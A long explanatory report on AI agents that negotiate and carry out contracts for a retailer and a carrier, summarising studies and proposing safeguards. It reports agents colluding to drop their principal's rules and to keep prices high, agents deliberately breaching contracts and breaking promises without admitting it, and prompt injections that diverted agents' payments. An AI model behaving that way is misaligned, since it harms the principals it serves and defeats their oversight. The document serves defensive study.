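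Once the agents had started colluding, it was hard to stop them. Cahyono told them that the reward had ended, but in later episodes both still approved unverified work 56% of the time with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy stopped the joint approvals when there was no reward, because the new agent always refused, but when the reward was still in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time.

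The agents together dropped a rule that belonged to the principal, although "collusion" is a harsh word for this, since no agent could have approved anything while following the rule. The best remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty work, the agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. The retailer should likewise make sure its agent can receive the whole temperature log, and should not reward the agent for the number of deliveries it accepts.

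### Safeguards

The cheapest way for a retailer to protect itself against collusion is to keep bids private. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had two sellers offer identical goods, so customers bought only from the cheaper one. Agents kept prices high when they saw their rival's full price history and set a new price every period. Prices fell close to cost when agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 periods. When the researchers changed one feature at a time in a related market, the two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the rival's price and shortening the history to a summary, although results varied widely between runs.

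Keeping bids private doesn't guarantee competition. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that didn't, the first could set a high price and the second could learn from its own sales to stay just below it. Both then charged more than cost. Privacy also makes second-price auctions harder to verify, because a rival's bid sets the winner's price, and showing the winner that signed bid would reveal it. An independent auditor could check it instead.

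Rival carriers' agents should have no open channel between them. If carriers need to hand deliveries to each other, a structured message giving the delivery and the handover price is enough. This blocks the quickest way to form a cartel, but the agents in Fish and colleagues' study raised prices without exchanging any messages.

Variety among the sellers' software helps prevent collusion only if the programs really differ. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion, but pairing a larger and a smaller language model did not. The smaller model followed the larger one. Two vendors that build on similar models may therefore offer the retailer little protection. The retailer can protect itself better by inviting another bidder. In Garra's experiment, a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level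 brought the agents' prices below the new competitive level.

Garra also tried two measures that didn't change the number of sellers. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market lowered the price-based score from 0.57 to 0.24. A penalty for sustained high prices, which the agents saw only as lower profit, lowered it to 0.08. These figures are rough, with only seven runs each. A buyer can't impose either measure on a carrier's agent, but a platform that hosts the bidding might be able to charge such a penalty.

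Logs are useful, but reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough to detect collusion. Lee and Park compared what agents wrote with how their prices moved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly stated cooperative aims and set its prices to match, while GPT-5 accurately described which prices it was responding to. An auditor looking for dishonest reasoning could have missed both. Lee and Park recommend auditing the prices. Bichler and colleagues say an audit must also cover how a company has set up its agent, including what the agent sees, because the same kind of model can compete or collude depending on the set-up.

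The retailer can start by using its own bid records to compare routes with two bidders and routes with five, and to look for carriers that never bid seriously in each other's regions. If a low bid brings a few days of low prices and prices then return to their old level, the pattern resembles the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. A change in the price of diesel could produce a similar pattern, so the retailer should treat the pattern as a reason to bring in a new bidder, not as proof of collusion.

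### What competition law covers

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices between companies. Neither mentions algorithms. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, so agents that keep prices high only by watching each other may fall outside its scope.

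Using an agent is not a defence if there was an agreement. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, a senior official in criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company remains liable when an algorithm sets its prices. A carrier whose agent discusses quotes with a rival's agent therefore takes a serious legal risk, even if no employee reads the messages.

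Shared vendors have already faced legal action. The Justice Department brought a case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues say the case targets the sharing of information that makes coordination possible. Harrington describes private lawsuits that accuse a vendor and the firms using its algorithm of an unlawful agreement. A carrier should ask its vendor whether rivals' confidential data influences the prices it recommends.

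Competition law is much less useful to a retailer whose agent has been waiving the retailer's rules for a carrier's agent, because the two companies aren't competitors. The retailer has to rely on its contracts with the carrier and with its agent's vendor, and on the limits it has placed on its agent.

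## Whether agents keep the contracts they negotiate

A contract protects the retailer only if the carrier fulfils it, and usually one side has to go first. If the retailer pays $80 in advance, the carrier can keep the money and avoid the $60 cost of delivery. If the carrier delivers first, the retailer can keep the goods and refuse to pay. Fear of going first can stop two companies from making a deal that would benefit both, which economists call a hold-up problem.

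Later events cause trouble even between honest companies. Suppose the carrier agrees to collect twelve pallets of fruit from a port and deliver them by noon on Tuesday, but then a strike closes the port for three days, making the deadline impossible to meet. The usual refund of $10 for each hour of delay comes to $720 on an $80 job. The carrier would never have agreed to a refund that large for a delay caused by a strike. No term covers who pays for the van's wasted trip.

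Such a contract is incomplete because it leaves some choices open and, in some situations, requires something impossible. A contingency clause is a term that applies only if a stated event happens. Here, one clause could move the deadline to 24 hours after the port reopens, and another could require the retailer to pay $20 for the wasted trip.

### A catering contract in ContractSim

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) tests how agents write contracts and how they carry them out. In its simulation, ContractSim, a customer's agent and a caterer's agent have up to 50 rounds to agree on a contract for pizza, pasta and soup. The contract then runs for eleven weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in even weeks, so the customer pays first. The agents can't talk or renegotiate after signing, and nobody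 enforces the contract. The models tested were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol.

The six settings differ mainly in how much can go wrong for the caterer. In the most predictable setting, prices never change and every order arrives in full. In the least predictable, mozzarella costs $1 or $3 a unit, up to half of an order may be missing, and up to two units of each stored ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer sees these prices and losses.

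For example, a delivery of one pizza, one pasta and one soup needs two units of each ingredient and is worth $21 to the customer in the low-value settings. The ingredients cost $8 in the calm setting, but in the uncertain one the caterer has to order four units of each to be sure of getting two, which costs $24 at average prices. If it orders three of each, it pays $18 but has only a 30% chance of getting enough of everything. Leftover ingredients make later weeks cheaper, so some contracts are still worthwhile, but only by a small margin.

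### How a contract becomes a constraint

A separate language model turns each contract's text into a list of prices, weekly deliveries, weekly payments and contingency clauses. A program can then compare this list with any record of what the two sides did and determine whether each kept the contract. Sajja and colleagues checked all 159 signed contracts by hand and found every list accurate.

The contract thus constrains the caterer's actions. A plan complies if it would satisfy the contract at least 95% of the time. The program works backwards from the last delivery to find the caterer's most profitable compliant plan. If no plan reaches 95%, it picks the most reliable one. This gives an estimate of what the contract is worth to each side and how likely the caterer is to be able to keep it.

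The same method supplies three reference players:

- The complier earns as much as it can without breaking the contract, whatever the other side does.
- The exploiter takes what a complier provides and gives nothing back. As a caterer it never delivers, and as a customer it never pays.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, and then stops for good.

### The contracts agents wrote

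The agents signed a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. When there was no uncertainty, some of these contracts were as good as any the two sides could have made. In four of the six settings, all nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the two most uncertain settings, only seven of the nine pairings did so in one and three in the other.

Each pairing negotiated only three contracts per setting, so "three of nine" is a rough figure. But the worst setting did allow mutually beneficial contracts. A simple program that lowered its demands over time, like many ANAC entrants, found some without seeing the other side's private information.

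Across all settings, 15% of the signed contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. Such contracts were very rare among the flagship models in Liang and Xu's experiment, probably because Liang and Xu gave their agents a formula for profit. A caterer's agent has to work out for itself what five deliveries will cost when prices and losses vary.

The agents also left out contingency clauses unless their instructions suggested them. They could have let the caterer replace a missing pizza with two pastas, make up a shortfall the following week, or accept a lower payment. When Sajja and colleagues told the agents to consider such clauses, the agents added more, but the contracts became hardly any easier to keep. A company should therefore supply tested clauses instead of asking its agent to invent them.

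### Breach against a cooperative counterpart

To test performance separately from negotiation, Sajja and colleagues gave new agents 180 contracts that a program had generated. The table shows how often each model broke the contract when its counterpart was a conditional complier that had done nothing wrong. It also shows how much more the model gained than a conditional complier in the same role:

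| Model | Breach as customer | Extra gain | Breach as caterer | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | $3 | 42% | $5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | $12 | 16% | −$8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90% | $22 | 29% | $6 |

GPT-5.6-Sol made 83% of the payments it owed to caterers that were keeping the contract, or about five in six, so the 90% figure does not mean it was almost completely dishonest. It typically withheld the last payment, after all the food had arrived.

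A caterer is tempted to stop delivering once it has received most of the money. In one contract that the paper prints in full, the customer has paid $173 of the $180 total by week 7, with two of the five deliveries still to come. The caterer has only $7 left to earn, but the ingredients for those deliveries cost at least $32 if it has none in stock. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned this way and deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

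The agents' instructions were to maximise their own gain and did not mention keeping promises. These breach rates are therefore evidence of how agents behave under such instructions, not of how the models would treat every contract. They are still relevant because a company could easily give its negotiating agent the same instructions.

Breach stayed common even as the chance of being able to keep the contract rose from 55% to 95%, and as contracts gained more contingency clauses. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the agents' reasoning and classified 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' as deliberate, averaged across the three models. Most of the caterers' other breaches were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the fewest contracts as a caterer, and about two thirds of its breaches were planning failures. These labels come from a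 single pass by one model, and many of GPT-5.6-Sol's breaches had no usable reasoning to classify.

Breach fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the prompt told agents not to break the contract first or warned that they could lose future business if they did breach it. Customers' gains then fell towards those of the conditional complier, so most of what they lost had come from breach. Caterers' gains ended up well below the conditional complier's, which suggests that they were poor at planning honest deliveries.

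The retailer can give its own agent such instructions, but the carrier writes the prompt for the carrier's agent.

### What going first costs

The agents were fairly good at noticing when a counterpart never performed, and they stopped performing themselves in at least 89% of the cases where they had the chance. But they couldn't recover money they had already spent. Even the conditional complier lost $56 on average as a customer, because it had paid before it could learn that no food was coming. As a caterer it lost nothing, because it saw the missed payment before it bought ingredients.

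The prospect of future business can protect whoever goes first. Sajja and colleagues prove that two sides who expect to keep dealing with each other can both rationally keep a contract if each puts enough value on the next deal. For each side, the value today of a dollar earned on the next deal must be at least

(*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

Here *R* is the profit from keeping the contract, *T* is the profit from breaking it while the other side keeps it, and *P* is the profit once both have stopped. For an $80 delivery, *R* is $20 for each side and *P* is zero. If the retailer pays in advance, the carrier's *T* is $80, so it gains from keeping the contract only if it values a dollar from the next delivery at 75 cents or more. If the retailer pays afterwards, its *T* is $100 and the threshold is 80 cents. If it pays $50 in advance and $30 on delivery, *T* is $50 for both sides and the threshold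 falls to 60 cents. Any doubt about whether there will be a next delivery makes the threshold harder to reach.

The proof assumes that each side always detects a breach and then never deals with the other again. A retailer is unlikely to drop a good carrier over one missing pallet. Within a single contract, a small breach at the end is particularly hard to deter, because the other side has little left to withhold.

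### Promises without a contract

Agents also break simpler promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models announce their moves publicly in six one-off games and then choose in private. The agents didn't do what they had announced in about 57% of scenarios. Most of the models usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise, so a company that searches its agent's reasoning for an admission would miss many cases.

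Whether an agent keeps its word depends as much on the game as on the model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Agents Lie* that the same model could be perfectly honest in one repeated game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as mere talk, so payoffs were unequal from the first round and stayed unequal through all ten. If the retailer's agent treats announcements as binding and the carrier's agent doesn't, the retailer will keep losing out.

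An agent can also fail because it is confused about what it has promised. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they have no means of doing. For example, a carrier's agent with no link to the dispatch system might promise to reroute a van. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace chat. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone told them to. In a delivery business, such an agent might cancel a van because a warehouse worker mentioned that nobody needed it. Smaller models kept promises even after the recipient had released them.

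### Code and natural-language contracts in CT-Bench

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. Depending on the board, both players can finish alone, only one can, or each needs the other.

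Six models, instructed to be selfish, played against copies of themselves. The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without a contract these promises weren't binding, and the agents broke 32% of them.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before moving, specifying which squares each would pay for. In the code version, a judge model turned the agreement into a structured list, and both players had to confirm it. In the natural-language version, the judge kept the whole conversation and decided at each move whether the agreement covered it. In both versions the chip payment then went through automatically, without the paying player having to decide again.

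| Result | No contract | Code | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players finish, all boards | 60% | 79% | 57% |
| Both finish, boards where each needs the other | 61% | 79% | 46% |
| Both do better than they could alone, boards where only one needs help | 0% | 6% | 9% |

Code contracts clearly helped players that needed each other. On boards where only one player needed help, the contracts raised that player's average score by 68%, but the stronger player did not gain significantly. An agent in the stronger position therefore often signed a contract that did little for its own principal. On independent boards, both players could finish without help, so the contracts had little to improve.

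Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract on boards where each player needed the other, even though the judge enforced them accurately, with only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved. Natural-language and code contracts both covered roughly 1.3 squares per player when each needed 2, so the agents had to arrange more help during the game. They proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game with code contracts but only 1.4 with natural-language ones. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as the reason in 94% of cases under natural-language contracts and 74% under code contracts.

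The agents treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete. The structured list may have made the gaps easier to see, and having to confirm it gave the agents another chance to check. The experiment can't separate the benefit of code from the benefit of that extra step. A retailer could have the agents negotiate in ordinary language and then confirm a list of obligations before anything becomes binding.

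### Why automatic enforcement matters

Agents in ContractSim and CT-Bench had similarly self-interested instructions, but a customer in ContractSim had to decide every payment week whether to pay, while a player in CT-Bench had no such choice after signing. CT-Bench therefore provides no evidence that signing makes agents more trustworthy.

When GPT-4.1 was paired with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other, Qwen kept only 6 of its 133 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged between 0 and 3 points. With code contracts, which worked without Qwen having to become more honest, GPT-4.1 averaged between 49 and 54 points.

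Enforcement matters most when one side has to wait for the other. Code contracts raised the share of games that both players finished by 19 points when players relied on promises, but by only 6 points, from 65% to 71%, in a version of the game where players swapped chips on the spot.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, supports the same conclusion. It tested six models in four games where each player is tempted to let the others down. In one two-player game, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. A contract that automatically moves 2 points from any defector to the other player removes the temptation, because cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

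Without any such mechanism, the agents achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Records of past behaviour raised this to 23–32%, and repeated play with the same partner raised it to 59%. Letting a trusted mediator choose their moves raised it to 70%, and contracts with automatic payments raised it to 80%. The retailer should therefore rely on a carrier's reputation only where it can't arrange automatic payment.

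A program can enforce payment automatically, but it can't deliver goods. The retailer and the carrier could have a bank hold the $80 and release it when the shop scans the pallets. This would prevent customers from withholding the last payment, their most common breach in ContractSim. If the pallets never arrive, the bank can return the money, but the retailer still won't have the goods. A scan also can't show whether the fruit is fit to eat, so somebody has to decide disputes about quality.

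### Before an agent takes on obligations

Fixed terms would have prevented some of these failures but not the deliberate breaches. The agents that broke contracts in ContractSim hadn't negotiated them, so the terms were already fixed from their point of view. A company that gives up runtime bargaining still needs protection against breach if agents control its counterpart's payments or deliveries.

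| Failure | Would fixed terms have avoided it? | What to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| An agent signs a contract that loses money when prices or losses vary | Yes, if the people drafting it allowed for bad weeks | A program that values the whole contract under many possible conditions |
| The contract has no clause for a likely event | Mostly, since experienced drafters know the common events | Standard clauses that agents can't remove |
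| A customer withholds the last payment | No | Money that a third party holds and releases on proof of delivery |
| A supplier stops when little money is left to earn | Only if the terms include a sensible payment schedule | Payments that keep pace with deliveries |
| A supplier runs out of stock or vans | No | A capacity check before signing and planning software afterwards |
| An agent promises something its company can't do | Yes | A menu limited to services the company can provide |
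| An agent drops a promise on the wrong person's word | Only if the terms name who may release it | A check on that person's identity |

The exit penalties in Sandholm and Lesser's contracts would also help when a carrier has a good reason to withdraw, as long as the carrier can't avoid paying them.

Wyse and colleagues expect precise code contracts to work less well in volatile conditions, because nobody can foresee every outcome. A program enforces a term automatically even when the term is wrong, so in the port strike it would take $720 from the carrier. The contract should therefore cap automatic refunds, perhaps at the $80 price, and let either side suspend a deadline by referring an unlisted event to a person. The agents can still work out a proposal for that person to approve, such as using another port for an extra $30.

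## Safety: manipulation, threats and limits on what an agent may sign

Automatic payment protects a company whose counterpart breaks its promises, but it also carries out contracts that an agent should never have signed. If a carrier tricks the retailer's agent into agreeing to $95 for every delivery this year, the payment program will pay $95 each time. Fixed terms prevent this because the agent has nothing to agree to, but the agent still reads the counterpart's messages, and some attacks work through those messages alone.

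### Misleading text in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study sales in which agents represent both the customer and the business. Each customer's agent looks for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor that offers certain items and features, such as outdoor seating. It questions the agents of several businesses, receives their proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

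In one experiment, businesses added manipulative text to their public descriptions. Some texts contained false claims of awards or popularity, and others contained warnings about competitors. Two contained prompt injections, the stronger of which was written as an emergency message. The researchers compared the payments these businesses received with those received under an honest description.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented reviews also led GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B to pay that business more.

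All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably handle the same texts better. A model that fails this test is certainly unsafe, but passing doesn't show that it is safe, because the businesses in the experiment didn't adapt their messages. A real attacker can rewrite a message until it works on a particular model.

None of these attacks required bargaining, because the text was in a description the agent read before it talked to anyone. A carrier could put similar text in a menu of terms, or in a delivery note under a yearly contract. With fixed terms, the text can't raise the price, but it might still get the retailer's agent to confirm a delivery that never arrived or to send out data it can access. A company that fixes its terms therefore still needs to restrict what its agent can read, send and pay.

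### The advantage of answering first

Bansal and colleagues also found that a seller can gain an advantage without writing anything misleading, by getting its proposal in first. When several businesses sent proposals, the customers' agents chose the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. In the market where GPT-4.1's choices were most even, it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

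Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best, but it was among the worst models at comparing proposals before accepting one. In some conditions it always accepted the first proposal. A company can't assume that a model that resists manipulation will also compare offers.

If all the proposals are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first, so these percentages don't measure lost money. Another of their experiments suggests that customers can lose out. When the researchers gave agents 100 search results to start from instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

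The retailer could end up choosing an expensive carrier with a fast server over a cheaper one that takes a minute to check its routes. The contract net already addresses this with a deadline for bids. If an ordinary program collects and ranks the bids, the language model can't stop before the deadline.

Fixed terms remove this problem only if the retailer has also chosen the carrier in advance. If it has yearly contracts with four carriers and lets its agent choose among them each morning, the agent may still pick whichever replies first.

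### Leaked limits and unread obligations

The carrier can profit from knowing the retailer's private limit only while the price is negotiable. Under a contract at $80, the carrier gains nothing this year by learning that the retailer would pay $100, although it can use the figure at renewal. A menu of options reveals a little more. If the retailer's agent chooses a whole-day window at $62 over a two-hour window at $80, the carrier learns that the wider window costs the retailer less than $18.

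In bounded bargaining, an agent's answers can reveal its limit even if the language model never sees that limit. Suppose the retailer's agent will accept any final offer up to $85. The carrier's agent could make a final offer of $95 for the first delivery, $94 for the second, and so on. The retailer's agent would first accept at $85, on the eleventh delivery, and from then on the carrier could ask for $85 every time. The retailer can make this harder by sending refused deliveries to another carrier, so that the carrier loses a job each time its offer is too high. In open bargaining, free text can also reveal information unrelated to price, such as a plan to close a shop.

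The arrangements differ most on obligations that nobody has reviewed. With fixed terms, people can read everything the company will owe. With bounded bargaining they can in effect do the same, because whole-dollar prices from $55 to $95 and three delivery windows allow 123 different deals, and a program can evaluate all of them before the agent makes its first offer. With open bargaining, no such list exists. The agent might promise the carrier all of next year's deliveries, accept automatic renewal, or give up the right to claim for damaged goods, and each clause could look harmless in the conversation where it came up.

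| Risk | Fixed terms | Bounded bargaining | Open bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Can misdirect orders, payments and data | Can also push the price to the edge of its range | Can also add any obligation the agent is able to sign |
| Leaked private limits | Matter at the next renewal | Cost money on every later deal | Cost money, and other plans may leak too |
| Unreviewed obligations | None, if people read the contract | None in a single deal, but many deals can add up | No upper limit |
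| Threats | The agent has nothing to concede | Can win a concession within the range | Can win anything the agent may sign |

Fixed terms come out best in every row, but they do nothing about deliberate breach, and they leave a company exposed when circumstances change and no person is available to respond.

### Threats and races to commit

A threat works only if its target can give something up. If the retailer's agent can't change any term, a carrier's agent that threatens to cancel tomorrow's deliveries gains nothing and has to find a person to threaten instead. The economist Thomas Schelling similarly argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a human negotiator without the authority to concede can be in a stronger position than one who has it.

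Some threats can work even when the terms are fixed. A carrier with $20,000 of a retailer's chilled food in its van could demand an extra $500 before opening the doors. The retailer's agent can only refuse and alert somebody, and the food may spoil before anyone answers.

Bargaining also rewards whoever commits first. Suppose a delivery costs the carrier $60 and is worth $100 to the retailer, and the carrier's agent proves that its software can't accept less than $90. The retailer's agent then does best to pay $90 and gain $10, because refusing gains it nothing. But the retailer's agent could have committed first to paying no more than $70. Whichever side commits first gets $30 of the $40 surplus, so each has a reason to commit before it has learned anything about the other. If both commit before seeing the other's message, no price meets both limits and the $40 is lost.

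People can make such commitments too, but others often doubt them, and software can make them more believable. For instance, a signed AP2 spending ceiling would show the carrier that the retailer's agent can't pay more unless the retailer signs a higher one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that if agents can inspect each other's decision rules, aggressive commitments become more credible and so more attractive. Inspection would also let agents verify cooperative commitments, so transparency could help or hurt.

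### Safe Pareto improvements

The principals can limit the damage beforehand without settling who should win. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for instructions to the delegates that guarantee a Pareto improvement however the delegates would have played. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and by default each commission has an army behind it. If both demand, there is a war. The countries could instead agree that neither commission may use an army, and that the commissions must treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The first number in each pair is the first country's payoff:

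| Commissions' choices | Default result | What the commissions play for under the agreement | What the countries get under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The second and third columns are identical, so the agreement gives the commissions no reason to act differently. It changes only the result of a clash, from −3 each to 1 each. Neither country has to predict what its commission will do.

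If the commissions followed the one strategy that is an equilibrium when both use it, each would make a demand one time in four, and they would clash one time in sixteen. The agreement would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If they never clashed, the agreement would have no effect. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the matching one. Otherwise, a country that kept its army could invade an unarmed neighbour and gain 5 while the neighbour lost 5.

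The retailer and the carrier could use the same idea. By default, there is no delivery if their agents fail to agree. The companies could agree that a two-hour delivery at $80 will go ahead if the negotiation fails, while both agents bargain as if failure still meant no delivery. Each company would then gain $20 from a failed negotiation instead of nothing, and successful negotiations would end as before.

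The ordinary $80 fallback described earlier is different because the agents know about it and neither would accept anything worse. A carrier that expected its agent to win $90 would therefore object to it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why such objections are common. Each side may expect, or claim to expect, its preferred result by default, so no single compromise looks like an improvement to both. An agreement that leaves the bargaining unchanged avoids that argument.

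They also show that payments between the principals make more of these agreements possible. In one of their games, each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, they lose 9 each. If both swerve, they gain 3 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. With payments and joint choices, the players can change these results to −2 each, 4 each, and 5 and 3. No player does worse in any of the three outcomes, and the incentives keep the same structure. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did.

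The 2024 paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* describes a version, called renegotiation, that may be easier for software to use. Each side submits a program that first works out what the default programs would do. If the defaults would clash and both submitted programs allow it, they replace the clash with a result that is better for both sides.

### Making an agent fear a harmless threat

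These agreements depend on the agents bargaining as if a clash would still do harm. A language model told that the delivery will go ahead regardless may hold out for more. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether developers can prevent a similar problem that arises with threats.

In their example, Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim that draws threats away from what he cares about. His agent must dislike Alice burning $100 exactly as much as her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's reputation is unharmed.

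The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would be equally burdensome for the threatener to carry out. They wanted the agent to respond to both the same way. Instructing it to do so in the prompt worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a three-step method with a separate conversation for each step. In this method, the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it stands for, and then responds to the rewritten version with no indication that it was changed. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

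The retailer could use the same separation by keeping the $80 fallback out of its agent's prompt. But Alice has to believe that Bob's agent cares about the burned money, and the carrier has to believe that the retailer's agent doesn't know about the fallback. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other side can check afterwards by observing what happened, such as a promise not to take a certain action. The carrier can check whether the retailer accepted the $80 delivery, but it can't check what was in the agent's prompt unless a neutral platform runs both agents. Surrogate goals also don't prevent extortion itself, so Bob may still lose his market.

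### Choosing among safe agreements

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the objection that the parties still have to choose among safe Pareto improvements. If the two countries could agree to settle a clash by peacefully giving the desert to the first country, the first would prefer that version and the second would want the opposite. In the delivery example, any fallback price between $60 and $100 is better for both parties than no delivery, so they will bargain over the fallback instead of the delivery, with the carrier proposing $95 and the retailer $65.

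Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a party can gain by accepting whichever safe agreement the other proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. Even a retailer that accepted a $95 fallback would gain $5 whenever bargaining failed. But if each company waits for the other to propose, they need another rule. In a symmetric game, a symmetric agreement is a natural choice. The retailer and the carrier can't easily find the midpoint of their limits because those limits are private, but they could use last year's price.

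The objection is weaker for companies than for agents that meet once. People can agree on a fallback when they draft the contract, then apply it to thousands of deliveries. If they can't agree, they are no worse off than before.

### How an agent should treat the other side

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's summary of the report, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its client, and how wary the agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One idea is for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Another summary, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？*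 (2026), adds that Anthropic is working on norms for how models should deal with one another. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Lawyers have a usable rule on honesty. The American Bar Association's Model Rules forbid them from making a false statement of material fact to the other side. Under the official comment, what a lawyer says about the price a client would accept doesn't ordinarily count as a statement of fact. If the same rule applied to agents, the retailer's agent could bluff about its price limit but couldn't invent a rival's quote.

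An agent may lose little by treating the other side well. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading the agent from Haiku to Opus made about six times as much difference. But colleagues swapping books have less at stake than companies negotiating prices. An agent that looks after a carrier's interests is spending its principal's money, so a company should decide how much it wants its agent to do this.

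The researchers also compared agents with human intermediaries. US stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

### A mandate for the retailer's agent

A company doesn't have to wait for such standards to limit its own agent. Suppose the retailer books 20 deliveries a day and wants bounded bargaining over two terms. Its mandate could look like this:

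| Part of the mandate | Setting |
|---|---|
| Open terms | Price and delivery window |
| Ranges | $55 to $95, and the three windows in the contract |
| Spending cap | $85 per delivery and $1,700 per day |
| Forbidden terms | Data access, exclusivity, volume commitments, renewal, changes to compensation |
| Profit check | The delivery's worth that day must exceed its price by at least $15 |
| Decisions for a person | Any request outside these limits, any threat, any carrier not on the approved list |
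| Log | Every message, offer and check, with the versions of the model, prompt and mandate in use |

The profit check needs a separate program with the retailer's own figures. On an ordinary day, it allows up to $85 for a two-hour window and $75 for a whole day. On one of the Fridays when a whole-day window is worth only $50, the check would allow at most $35. That is below the contract's minimum price, so the agent can't book the whole day, which a flat $85 cap would have allowed.

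This program, not the language model, should hold the retailer's signing key. Even if the counterpart manipulates the model, the model's proposals have no effect until they pass the checks. The program also keeps the $85 limit and the $15 margin out of the model's prompt. When a proposal fails, the program should tell the agent only to try again or stop, because an explanation would reveal the limit to the model.

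Checking each deal separately isn't enough. If an agent books every delivery twice, each booking may pass the profit check even though the second van has nothing to carry. The program should therefore match each booking to an order in the retailer's own system. The daily cap limits the damage if this matching fails too.

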